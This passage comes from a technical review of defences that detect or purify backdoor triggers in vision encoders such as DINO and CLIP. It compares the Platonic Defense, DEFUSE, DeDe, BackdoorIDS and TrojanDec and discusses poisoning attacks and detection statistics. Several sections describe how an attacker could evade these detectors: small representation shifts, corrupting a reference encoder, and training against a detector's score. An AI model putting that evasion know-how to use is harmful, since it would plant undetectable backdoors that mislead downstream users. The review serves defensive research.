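The purifier follows this direction in steps while reducing the noise level. It outputs a vector in the suspect encoder's coordinates, which an existing downstream classifier can use.

The higher the noise level, the less weight the purifier gives to the suspect encoder's output. Suppose a representation is a single number, close to −1 for bananas and averaging 1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The references indicate a dog, but the denoiser receives −1 from the suspect encoder. At a noise level of 1, the best estimate is 0.92, which is clearly a dog. At a noise level of 0.1, it is −0.60, which is closer to the value for bananas.

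### What the theory guarantees

Chen and colleagues prove two propositions about the energy. The first concerns an ideal energy $E^\star = -\log p(z\mid r) + \psi(r)$, where $r$ stands for all the references' representations and $\psi$ is any function of them. It states that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{mismatched}}[E^\star]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}[E^\star] \;\ge\; I(Z;R)$$

where $I(Z;R)$ is the mutual information between the suspect encoder's representations and the references'. In other words, the more the encoders have in common, the further apart the average energies of matched and randomly mismatched pairs.

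Suppose half of all images show dogs and half show bananas, and each representation records only which of the two an image shows. Suppose also that the suspect encoder agrees with a single reference on 99% of clean images. The mutual information is then 0.64. With $\psi=0$, the average energy is 0.06 for matched pairs and 2.31 for random mismatches. The gap of 2.25 is well above the guaranteed minimum.

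But an attacker chooses the mismatch instead of drawing it at random. In this example, representing a dog as a banana gives an energy of $-\log 0.01 = 4.6$. This is easier to detect than the average random mismatch, because half of the random pairs show the same thing. A wolf target can be much harder to detect. Suppose that when the reference indicates a dog, the suspect encoder's clean representation is a dog 70% of the time and a wolf 30% of the time. Representing the dog as a wolf then gives an energy of only 1.2, compared with 0.36 for the correct representation. The attacker can choose a target that is likely given the references' outputs, and the proposition sets no minimum energy for that choice.

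The second proposition turns the gap between averages into a guarantee for individual images. Let $\gamma$ be the gap for the trained network, and let $\kappa$ measure how widely energies vary around their averages (formally, the energies are sub-Gaussian with parameter $\kappa$). With a threshold halfway between the two averages, the share of errors on each side is at most $\exp(-\gamma^2/8\kappa^2)$, and

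$$\text{AUROC} \ge 1-2\exp\left(-\frac{\gamma^2}{8\kappa^2}\right)$$

With $\gamma=7$ and $\kappa=1$, the bound guarantees an AUROC of at least 0.996. But the only general value of $\kappa$ that the paper provides is $(b-a)/2$, for an energy that always lies between $a$ and $b$. The gap $\gamma$ can't be larger than $b-a$, so the bound is then at most $1-2e^{-1/2}\approx-0.21$, which guarantees nothing because AUROC is never negative. With the same $\kappa$, a sharper version in the paper's appendix guarantees at most 0.63.

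A useful guarantee therefore needs a smaller $\kappa$, which depends on how much the energies actually vary. On one backdoored CLIP encoder, Chen and colleagues measured a gap of 3.24. To guarantee an AUROC of 0.95 from this gap, $\kappa$ would have to be about 0.6 or less, but they don't report $\kappa$.

Even a good guarantee wouldn't cover an attack that moves the representation of a dog image just far enough for the classifier to change its label. In the earlier example with $\alpha=10$ and $\beta=-5$, if the attack lowers the average similarity only from 0.85 to 0.6, the energy is −1. This is below the threshold of 0, so the detector accepts the image.

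### Results on backdoored encoders

Chen and colleagues tested the defence on seven backdoors in DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, using ImageNet. They planted each one by further training a finished encoder on a small set of poisoned images, with an extra loss term that preserved its normal behaviour. This made the poisoning attacks much stronger than in the original papers. SSL-Backdoor, for example, reached an ASR of almost 100%, compared with 9% to 29% in Saha and colleagues' tests.

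| Attack | ASR before purification | ASR after purification | AUROC of the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | 99.96% | 0.10% | 0.99 |
| CorruptEncoder | 99.90% | 0.30% | 1.00 |
| CTRL | 99.96% | 1.98% | 0.99 |
| BLTO | 94.44% | 3.31% | 0.84 |
| Noisy Alignment | 100% | 18.15% | 0.95 |
| BadEncoder | 100% | 0.16% | 0.84 |
| DRUPE | 100% | 0.03% | 0.99 |
| Average | 99.18% | 3.43% | 0.94 |

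Purification raised average accuracy on triggered images from 0.60% to 66.49%, and clean accuracy afterwards was 77.47%. The purifier therefore usually blocked the attacker's label and restored the correct one. About 30% of triggered images still received a wrong label other than the target, but about 23% of clean images were also misclassified.

Noisy Alignment was the hardest attack to remove. In a separate experiment with this attack, training one network to do both detection and purification raised poisoned accuracy from 45.8% to 59.6% and cut ASR from 18.2% to 4.2%. On a CLIP encoder, however, the same change lowered poisoned accuracy from 55.4% to 51.4%.

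Detection was less consistent than purification. Beatrix had a higher average AUROC than the new detector, 0.97, though it needs much more access to the encoder. The new detector's AUROC was only 0.84 on BLTO and BadEncoder. BLTO's trigger resembles its target, so it might also affect the references, but this can't explain the result for BadEncoder, which uses an ordinary patch. Another possible explanation is that some triggered representations are unlike those of any clean image. The network's mismatched examples combine only normal representations, so it never learns to score abnormal ones.

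The defence also worked on two CLIP encoders, one with Carlini and Terzis's backdoor and one with BadCLIP. ASR fell to 0.00% on both, with an average poisoned accuracy of 54.80% and a clean accuracy of 64.03%. Before purification, the encoders' clean accuracy was about 50% on a sample of 1,000 images, so the purifier seems to have added information from the references as well as removing the trigger's effect.

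Chen and colleagues also tried captions as references and report that this version remains effective. They wrote one set of captions from each image's true class, which a defender wouldn't know, and generated another by having vision-language models describe the images. Koepke and colleagues' results suggest that captions would be less useful when the target closely resembles the real object.

### Small changes are harder to detect

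Chen and colleagues also tested five adversarial attacks, which need no backdoor and here aim for any wrong label. Purification reduced their average ASR from 99.56% to 36.32%. The remaining ASR overstates the attacks' effect because it counts every wrong label, and the classifier also got 21.4% of clean images wrong.

The detector did much worse on these images, with an average AUROC of 0.76. It did worst on the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that causes an error. Its AUROC there was 0.53, hardly better than guessing, but the purifier did best on this attack, recovering the right answer for 75% of images. Both results would make sense if the attack moves a representation only just across the classifier's boundary. The representation would still fit the references fairly well, so the detector would miss it, but a small correction would be enough to repair it.

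A backdoor could imitate this behaviour. The attacker could train the encoder to move triggered images only part of the way to the target, or add a penalty for disagreeing with the references, DINOv2 and SigLIP2, which anyone can download. Chen and colleagues tested an attacker who knows the defence, but that attacker corrupts the references instead.

### When the references are corrupted

For this test, Chen and colleagues used four references. They added AIMv2, which learns by predicting parts of images and text in sequence, and VLM2Vec, which takes its representations from a large vision-language model. The next table shows some of the results after purification.

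| Corrupted references | CA | PA | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| DINOv2 | 59.0% | 58.9% | 0.0% |
| AIMv2 | 59.6% | 59.6% | 0.0% |
| VLM2Vec | 60.0% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| SigLIP2 | 32.7% | 32.4% | 25.7% |
| DINOv2 and AIMv2 | 49.5% | 49.1% | 0.0% |
| DINOv2 and SigLIP2 | 4.3% | 4.1% | 70.3% |
| All except SigLIP2 | 34.9% | 34.3% | 3.9% |
| All except AIMv2 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 96.0% |
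| All four | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

Corrupting a single reference encoder usually did little harm, but corrupting SigLIP2 alone did more damage than corrupting the other three together. The denoiser seems to have learned to rely mainly on SigLIP2, perhaps because SigLIP2's representations best predicted the suspect encoder's. Adding references therefore doesn't necessarily make the defence safer. A defender might reduce this dependence by training the denoiser with individual references missing or wrong.

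The detector might tolerate corruption better, because its training includes examples in which only some of the references disagree. The test covered only purification.

Chen and colleagues also do not make clear how they corrupted the references. They mark a corrupted reference as one that "receives the backdoored image", which suggests that the others received the same picture without the trigger. This would explain why clean and poisoned accuracy are equal when no reference is corrupted, even though poisoned accuracy was nine points lower in the main CLIP tests. In real use, every reference receives the image with the trigger, so the defence may do somewhat worse than it does in the table.

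### Why not use the trusted encoder instead?

A defender who has DINOv2 and trusts it could replace the suspect encoder with it. DINOv2 is generally stronger than DINO, so in the main tests replacing DINO would probably have worked better than repairing its output.

One reason to keep the suspect encoder is compatibility. A company may have built dozens of classifiers, or an index of millions of pictures, on the encoder's vectors, and it would have to rebuild them all if it switched encoders. The purifier returns vectors that the existing systems can use.

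The suspect encoder may also be better than the independent one at a specialised task. An encoder trained on ultrasound images could distinguish tissues that DINOv2 can't, but a comparison with DINOv2 might still reveal when a trigger makes the suspect encoder represent one kind of scan as a completely different one. A detector suits this case because it leaves the specialised representation unchanged when it detects no attack.

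The purifier suits it less well. In the test with corrupted references, clean accuracy fell along with poisoned accuracy and stayed within 0.7 points of it. When all four references were corrupted, the purifier failed even on clean images, which the suspect encoder represents correctly. The output therefore seems to depend almost entirely on the references. If so, purification converts the references' representation of an image into the suspect encoder's coordinates, and it would lose any detail that only the suspect encoder captures.

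A simpler translation might be enough. A defender could train a small network to predict the suspect encoder's vector from DINOv2's alone. After training, this network wouldn't need the suspect encoder, so a trigger could affect it only through DINOv2. Chen and colleagues don't compare their purifier with this alternative or with a classifier built directly on a reference encoder, so it is hard to tell how much the denoiser contributes.

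### References that share the same poison

The detector may miss a backdoor if the suspect encoder and its references learned from the same poisoned web images. Koepke and colleagues point out that overlapping internet data is a likely reason for broad agreement between models. This overlap makes references useful for comparison, but it could also make them unsafe to rely on.

Independent encoders are likely to share a backdoor mainly when the attacker poisons training data. Republishing an altered encoder doesn't affect a copy of DINOv2 downloaded from Meta, but poisoned data can reach several developers at once, and some poisoning attacks, such as BLTO, work across training methods.

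The defender can respond by choosing references with separate training data. Huh and colleagues describe earlier work that joined part of a network trained on ImageNet to part of one trained on photographs of places, with only a simple learned layer between them. The combined network still performed well, so networks can develop compatible representations without sharing training images. A reference would also be safer if it was trained before the suspect encoder's data went online, or on a small collection that people have checked. But these encoders may be weaker, and Huh and colleagues found that weaker models agree less, which would make false alarms more likely.

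### How black-box is it?

The defence needs a set of clean images and the suspect encoder's representation of each one, but not the encoder's weights, gradients or original training data. Chen and colleagues used part of ImageNet that didn't overlap with the images used for poisoning. They didn't test what happens if the defender's images include triggered ones. The network might then learn to treat it as normal when the reference encoders represent an image as a dog and the suspect encoder represents it as a banana. They did test this for DEFUSE and found little effect, but DEFUSE uses a pretrained image generator, so the result may not carry over.

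The defender also has to train a new network for each suspect encoder, and again whenever the provider changes it. By a rough count, the default transformer has 340 million weights, about four times as many as the DINO encoder it protects. Training takes five passes through the images, but the defender can store the representations and query the encoder only once per image. Training the network still takes far less computation than training an encoder on hundreds of millions of images.

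Checking an incoming image takes one query to the suspect encoder and one pass through each reference. Detection then needs a single pass through the transformer, which is quick because it processes only three vectors. Purification needs many more passes. In a comparison of settings, a 10-step version used 36 passes and had the highest average poisoned accuracy, at 60.3%, but Chen and colleagues use 20 steps by default to be cautious. Two steps were enough for Carlini and Terzis's backdoor, but on Noisy Alignment they reduced accuracy to 11.2%.

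The defender can set the detector's threshold without triggered images by shuffling clean representations to make mismatched pairs, then choosing the midpoint between the average energies of the matched and mismatched pairs. This threshold may be too high to catch attacks that move a representation only slightly. The defender could instead choose a threshold that wrongly flags, say, 1% of clean images. Chen and colleagues report only AUROC for the detector, so the share of triggered images it would catch at that threshold is unknown.

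All the main tests used ImageNet photographs, and the network was trained on images of the same kind. On X-rays or satellite pictures, the encoders may agree less, or agree in ways that didn't occur in the training data, and clean images could then get high energies. To correct this, a defender would probably need clean images from the new domain. A hospital might have them, but a provider serving many unknown customers might not.

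## How the test-time defences compare

Most results for the test-time defences come from the people who designed them, and each group used its own encoders, images and versions of the attacks. For example, SSL-Backdoor's ASR before any defence was 51% in the DEFUSE tests and almost 100% in the Platonic Defense tests. DeDe, which rebuilds a masked image, is the best basis for comparing papers because three later papers also report results for it.

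### DeDe in four papers

Hou and colleagues, who designed DeDe, found it highly accurate, but the later results are much worse.

| Attack | *DeDe* (AUROC) | *BackdoorIDS* (TPR, FPR) | *DEFUSE* (AUPRC) | *The Platonic Defense* (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 0.98 | 89.01%, 18.50% | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| DRUPE | 1.00 | 69.94%, 20.94% | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Carlini and Terzis | 1.00 | – | 0.59 | 0.69 |
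| BadCLIP, vision transformer | 0.93 | 55.12%, 27.97% | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| BadVision | – | 7.00%, 29.68% | – | – |

DeDe did worse than guessing on BadVision, flagging 7% of triggered images and 30% of clean ones. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of the photographs, which makes them hard to reconstruct. That could explain the false alarms, but not why DeDe flagged triggered images less often than clean ones.

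The choice of images probably explains part of the gap on BadEncoder. Huang and colleagues trained DeDe's decoder on STL-10 and tested it on house numbers, which STL-10 doesn't contain. Hou and colleagues also tried a decoder trained on STL-10, and its FPR was only 3%. But their test images came from CIFAR-10, which shares nine of its ten classes with STL-10, so the decoder had seen similar objects.

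Chen and colleagues attribute DeDe's poor results in the DEFUSE tests to image size. They used 224×224-pixel images and write that the original tests used 64×64, but Hou and colleagues actually used 32×32 images for the ResNet-18 encoders and 224×224 for CLIP. Both groups used 224×224 images to test DeDe on Carlini and Terzis's backdoor in CLIP, yet Hou and colleagues report an AUROC of 1.00 and Chen and colleagues report an AUPRC of 0.59. Image size therefore can't explain the whole difference.

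The triggers may also matter. In Hou and colleagues' CLIP test, the pictures rebuilt from triggered images were missing pixels in a grid pattern but otherwise looked much like the originals. DeDe was therefore detecting a breakdown of the decoder rather than a wrong object, and another trigger might not cause that breakdown. DeDe also has more trouble with smaller triggers, and the usual trigger in the DEFUSE tests covered only 5% of the image, while BadEncoder's white square covered 10% of a small image.

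In the Platonic Defense tests, DeDe reduced the average attack success rate across seven attacks to 34%, but clean accuracy fell from about 76% to 30%. These results don't measure the original DeDe, which only flags suspicious images. Chen and colleagues adapted its decoder to purify them.

Even the accuracy figures for detection alone measure different things. Hou and colleagues removed flagged images before measuring accuracy, so false alarms had little effect on it. Huang and colleagues counted every flagged image as an error, and clean accuracy with DeDe fell from 79% to 64% on BadEncoder.

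### Results from similar tests

BackdoorIDS and DEFUSE were tested against BadCLIP under nearly the same conditions. Both tests used a CLIP encoder with a ViT-B/32 network, ImageNet photographs and "banana" as the target. BackdoorIDS caught 95.8% of triggered images and flagged 25.8% of clean ones. DEFUSE caught 92.2% of triggered images, and its precision implies that it flagged about 19% of clean ones if half the images carried a trigger.

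BackdoorIDS and DEFUSE have similar gaps between TPR and FPR, at 70 and 74 percentage points respectively. BackdoorIDS reaches 80 with its coarser 8×8 grid. Neither method is clearly better on this evidence, especially as BadCLIP's ASR was almost 100% in one test and 89% in the other.

Two of the papers also test ZIP, the purifier that blurs an image and restores its detail. ZIP reduced BadEncoder's ASR to 16% on Huang and colleagues' small house-number images but left it at 100% on the ImageNet photographs in the Platonic Defense tests. In those tests, ZIP cut ASR below 1% for CTRL and BLTO, whose triggers spread faint changes over the image, but left it at almost 100% for the other five attacks on image-only encoders. This fits ZIP's known weakness against large patches.

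The Platonic purifier restored the right answer more often than DEFUSE. On CLIP encoders with Carlini and Terzis's backdoor or BadCLIP, its average poisoned accuracy was 55%, compared with 22% and 28% for DEFUSE on the same two attacks. The encoders in the two papers differed slightly, but probably not enough to explain the gap. ZIP averaged 10% in the Platonic Defense tests.

### False alarms when triggers are rare

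How many alarms are real depends on the share of incoming images that carry a trigger. If this share is $\pi$, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\cdot\text{TPR}}{\pi\cdot\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot\text{FPR}}$$

Huang and colleagues' BadCLIP test had 2,500 triggered images and 47,500 clean ones, so $\pi$ was 5%. With a TPR of 95.84% and an FPR of 25.76%, BackdoorIDS correctly flagged about 2,396 triggered images and wrongly flagged about 12,236 clean ones, so about 16% of the images it flagged were triggered. At the same TPR and FPR, that share would fall to about 0.4% if one image in 1,000 carried a trigger.

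For half of all alarms to be real, the two terms in the denominator must be equal, which gives

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\text{TPR}$$

At the same TPR, the detector would need an FPR of 5.0% when 5% of images are triggered, and 0.096% when one in 1,000 is. Huang and colleagues measured an FPR about 270 times the second figure.

The next table shows the same calculation for other results. The TrojanDec row is for BadEncoder's backdoor in CLIP on a traffic-sign task, and the other rows are for BadCLIP.

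| Detector | TPR | FPR | Real alarms if 5% of images are triggered | Real alarms if 0.1% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BackdoorIDS, 16×16 grid | 95.8% | 25.8% | 16% | 0.4% |
| BackdoorIDS, 8×8 grid | 86.4% | 6.7% | 41% | 1.3% |
| DEFUSE | 92.2% | about 19% | 21% | 0.5% |
| TrojanDec | 99.0% | 1.3% | 80% | 7% |

TrojanDec comes closest to what a defender would need. Liu and colleagues tested it on house numbers with Google's ImageNet encoder and measured an FPR of 0.10% and a TPR of 99.8%. At those rates, about half the alarms would be real even if only one input in 1,000 contained a trigger. But on traffic signs, with the same encoder, TrojanDec's FPR was 3.2%. It also assumes that the trigger is a patch.

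BackdoorIDS might raise fewer false alarms if its clustering radius were set from many more than five masked copies. Huang and colleagues found that this brought FPR close to zero, while TPR stayed well above that of the other detectors. The later copies differ more from one another, so the radius grows and fewer clean images split into two clusters. But "close to zero" on a graph could still mean an FPR of 1%, which is ten times too high for a system where one in 1,000 images has a trigger.

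Small tests can't settle whether an FPR is low enough. The BadVision test had 1,900 clean images, so even a detector that flagged none of them could plausibly have a true FPR as high as 0.16%. The test had only 100 triggered images, so the 97% TPR for BackdoorIDS is also uncertain by several percentage points.

A detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms when few inputs contain triggers. When Hou and colleagues put triggers in 1% of their test images, DeDe's AUROC on BadEncoder was 0.978, with a TPR of 92.0% and an FPR of 8.3%, but only about one in ten of the images it flagged contained a trigger.

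### DEFUSE's test with 1% of the data poisoned

Chen and colleagues also tested several detectors on a harder task, in which 1% of the data was poisoned and each defence could remove at most 10% of the data. They used the detectors to filter training data rather than to check incoming images. Removing 10% of the images at random would remove about 10% of the poisoned ones.

| Attack | Found by DeDe | Found by the density detector | Found by DEFUSE | ASR without a defence | ASR after DEFUSE |
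|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | 12.2% | 8.5% | 43.8% | 51.2% | 49.1% |
| BadEncoder | 15.9% | 13.6% | 39.4% | 84.1% | 87.9% |
| Carlini and Terzis | 16.0% | 93.8% | 92.6% | 95.2% | 0.0% |
| BadCLIP | 9.3% | 19.5% | 73.4% | 88.9% | 73.1% |

Almost all the defences failed. DEFUSE and the density detector stopped Carlini and Terzis's attack, but neither stopped any of the other three. DEFUSE found far more poisoned images than DeDe, but it missed enough of them that the backdoors still worked.

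With the same kind of classifier that had helped PatchSearch, however, DEFUSE found at least 99.8% of the poisoned images and reduced ASR to 0.1% or less. The classifier can learn what the trigger looks like from the images DEFUSE has already flagged. A test-time defender checking a single image has no such collection, although the defender might build one up over time.

The limit on removals keeps FPR at or below about 10%. In the main DEFUSE test, the detector caught 93% of BadEncoder's triggered images at an implied FPR of 17%, but it caught 39% here. This suggests DEFUSE may miss many more triggers when the defender allows fewer false alarms. But the two tests differ in other ways, and DEFUSE's TPR on Carlini and Terzis's attack hardly changed.

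The test is also artificial for BadEncoder and BadCLIP, because an attacker who controls training would have no reason to let a defender filter the data.

### Setting a threshold without triggered images

A defender can limit a detector's false-positive rate using clean images alone. For a rate of about 1%, the defender scores a large set of clean images and sets the threshold so that 1% of them are flagged. A rate of 0.1% requires a much larger set, because with 1,000 images the threshold would depend on a single score. This method works only while incoming images resemble the clean set, and the defender can't use it to estimate how many triggered images the detector will catch.

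Researchers often choose settings in ways that a defender couldn't:

- For DEFUSE, Chen and colleagues study how the best threshold varies by choosing the value that maximises Youden's J, which is TPR minus FPR. Calculating TPR requires known triggered images.
- For DeDe, the rates that Hou and colleagues report seem to come from a threshold that a defender can't find without triggered images.
- For BackdoorIDS, Huang and colleagues choose the scaling factor by hand.
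- TrojanDec uses a statistical test to decide between one group and two, so it has no score threshold to tune. The defender still has to choose the mask size.
- For the Platonic detector, Chen and colleagues report only AUROC.

Youden's J is also a poor guide when triggers are rare, because it gives TPR and FPR equal weight. If 1,000 of a million images contain triggers, raising TPR by one percentage point catches 10 more attacks, while raising FPR by one point adds 9,990 false alarms.

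Tuning a threshold on known triggers uses knowledge of the attack that a black-box, attack-agnostic defence shouldn't need. Suppose clean images mostly score above 0.3 in DEFUSE, where low scores are suspicious, and dogs with a banana trigger score about 0.05. A defender who tunes on the banana trigger might choose a threshold of 0.1. If the real attacker's target is a wolf, triggered dogs might score 0.2, and the detector would miss them all. A threshold of 0.25 would catch them with few extra false alarms, but the defender couldn't learn that from the banana images.

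The same problem affects other design choices. For example, Hou and colleagues changed DeDe's masking and training data specifically for the CTRL attack. Using triggered images to measure a finished detector is reasonable, but a fair test would use attacks that were not used to choose its settings.

### Which adaptive attacks the researchers tried

Only three of the five papers test attacks designed to get past the defence. Liu and colleagues tried a trigger larger than TrojanDec's mask, triggers at random positions and a faint overlay, though they judged the overlay attack itself unsuccessful. Chen and colleagues attacked DEFUSE by optimising small changes to the incoming image and by poisoning the images used to fine-tune the generator. The third paper, on the Platonic Defense, tests corrupted reference encoders but measures the effect only on purification.

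Huang and colleagues tested BackdoorIDS with random noise and JPEG compression. These are useful tests of ordinary image damage, but they don't cover an attacker who designs a trigger to fade gradually under masking. Hou and colleagues didn't test DeDe against any adaptive attack.

The attacker does not train the encoder itself to evade the detector in any of the five papers. An attacker who controls training could add the detector's score to the objective, so that triggered images reach the target while scoring as close to normal as possible. DRUPE, which evaded Beatrix with almost no loss of ASR, shows how effective this approach can be.

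Such an attack might be harder against DEFUSE or the Platonic Defense, because the attacker can't make a banana's representation match a photograph of a dog. But the attacker could choose a more similar target, or move the representation only as far as the classifier requires. Neither paper tests such an attack.

### Who ran the tests

The later tests of DeDe are not all independent of one another. Tuo Chen is the lead author of *DEFUSE* and *The Platonic Defense*, and also led the work on the Noisy Alignment attack, which included another unfavourable test of DeDe. Only Huang and colleagues provide a check from outside Chen's group.

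Researchers in this field often work on both attacks and defences. Two of TrojanDec's three authors, Yupei Liu and Jinyuan Jia, also helped to create BadEncoder, the attack they used in most of their tests. They therefore know the attack well, but their involvement also makes tests by other groups more valuable. Chen's purifier did worse on Noisy Alignment, his own attack, than on any other backdoor, so there is no sign that he chose it to make the defence look good.

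DeDe is the only one of the five defences that any of the other papers includes in its comparisons. Chen and colleagues don't compare DEFUSE with the Platonic Defense on the same encoders, although that would show whether generating a picture is worth the extra computation.

### Requirements, results and gaps

The next table covers the five defences designed for encoders. Results come from each method's own paper unless otherwise noted, and the last column lists the conditions most likely to change them.

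| Defence | What it needs besides the encoder's outputs | Queries per image | Main results | Important conditions not tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BackdoorIDS | A scaling factor suited to the encoder | About 192 | TPR 83–97%, FPR 17–28% | CTRL, BLTO, GhostEncoder and INACTIVE; redundant triggers; any adaptive attacker |
| TrojanDec | A suitable mask size; a diffusion model for repairs | 325 on small images | Misses up to 1.2% of BadEncoder's triggers, with FPR mostly below 2% | A successful whole-image attack; several copies of a trigger |
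| DeDe | Unlabelled images for training a decoder | 1 | AUROC 0.91–1.00; 0.68–0.86 on four attacks in the Platonic Defense tests | Any adaptive attacker |
| DEFUSE | About a million mostly clean images; an image generator; a reference encoder | 1 | TPR 76–98%, implied FPR 8–23%; PA 22–28% after repair | Targets that resemble the original object; a poisoned reference encoder |
| Platonic Defense | Clean images; trusted reference encoders | 1 | AUROC 0.84–1.00; average PA 66% on DINO and 55% on CLIP after repair | FPR at a fixed threshold; similar targets; images unlike ImageNet photographs |
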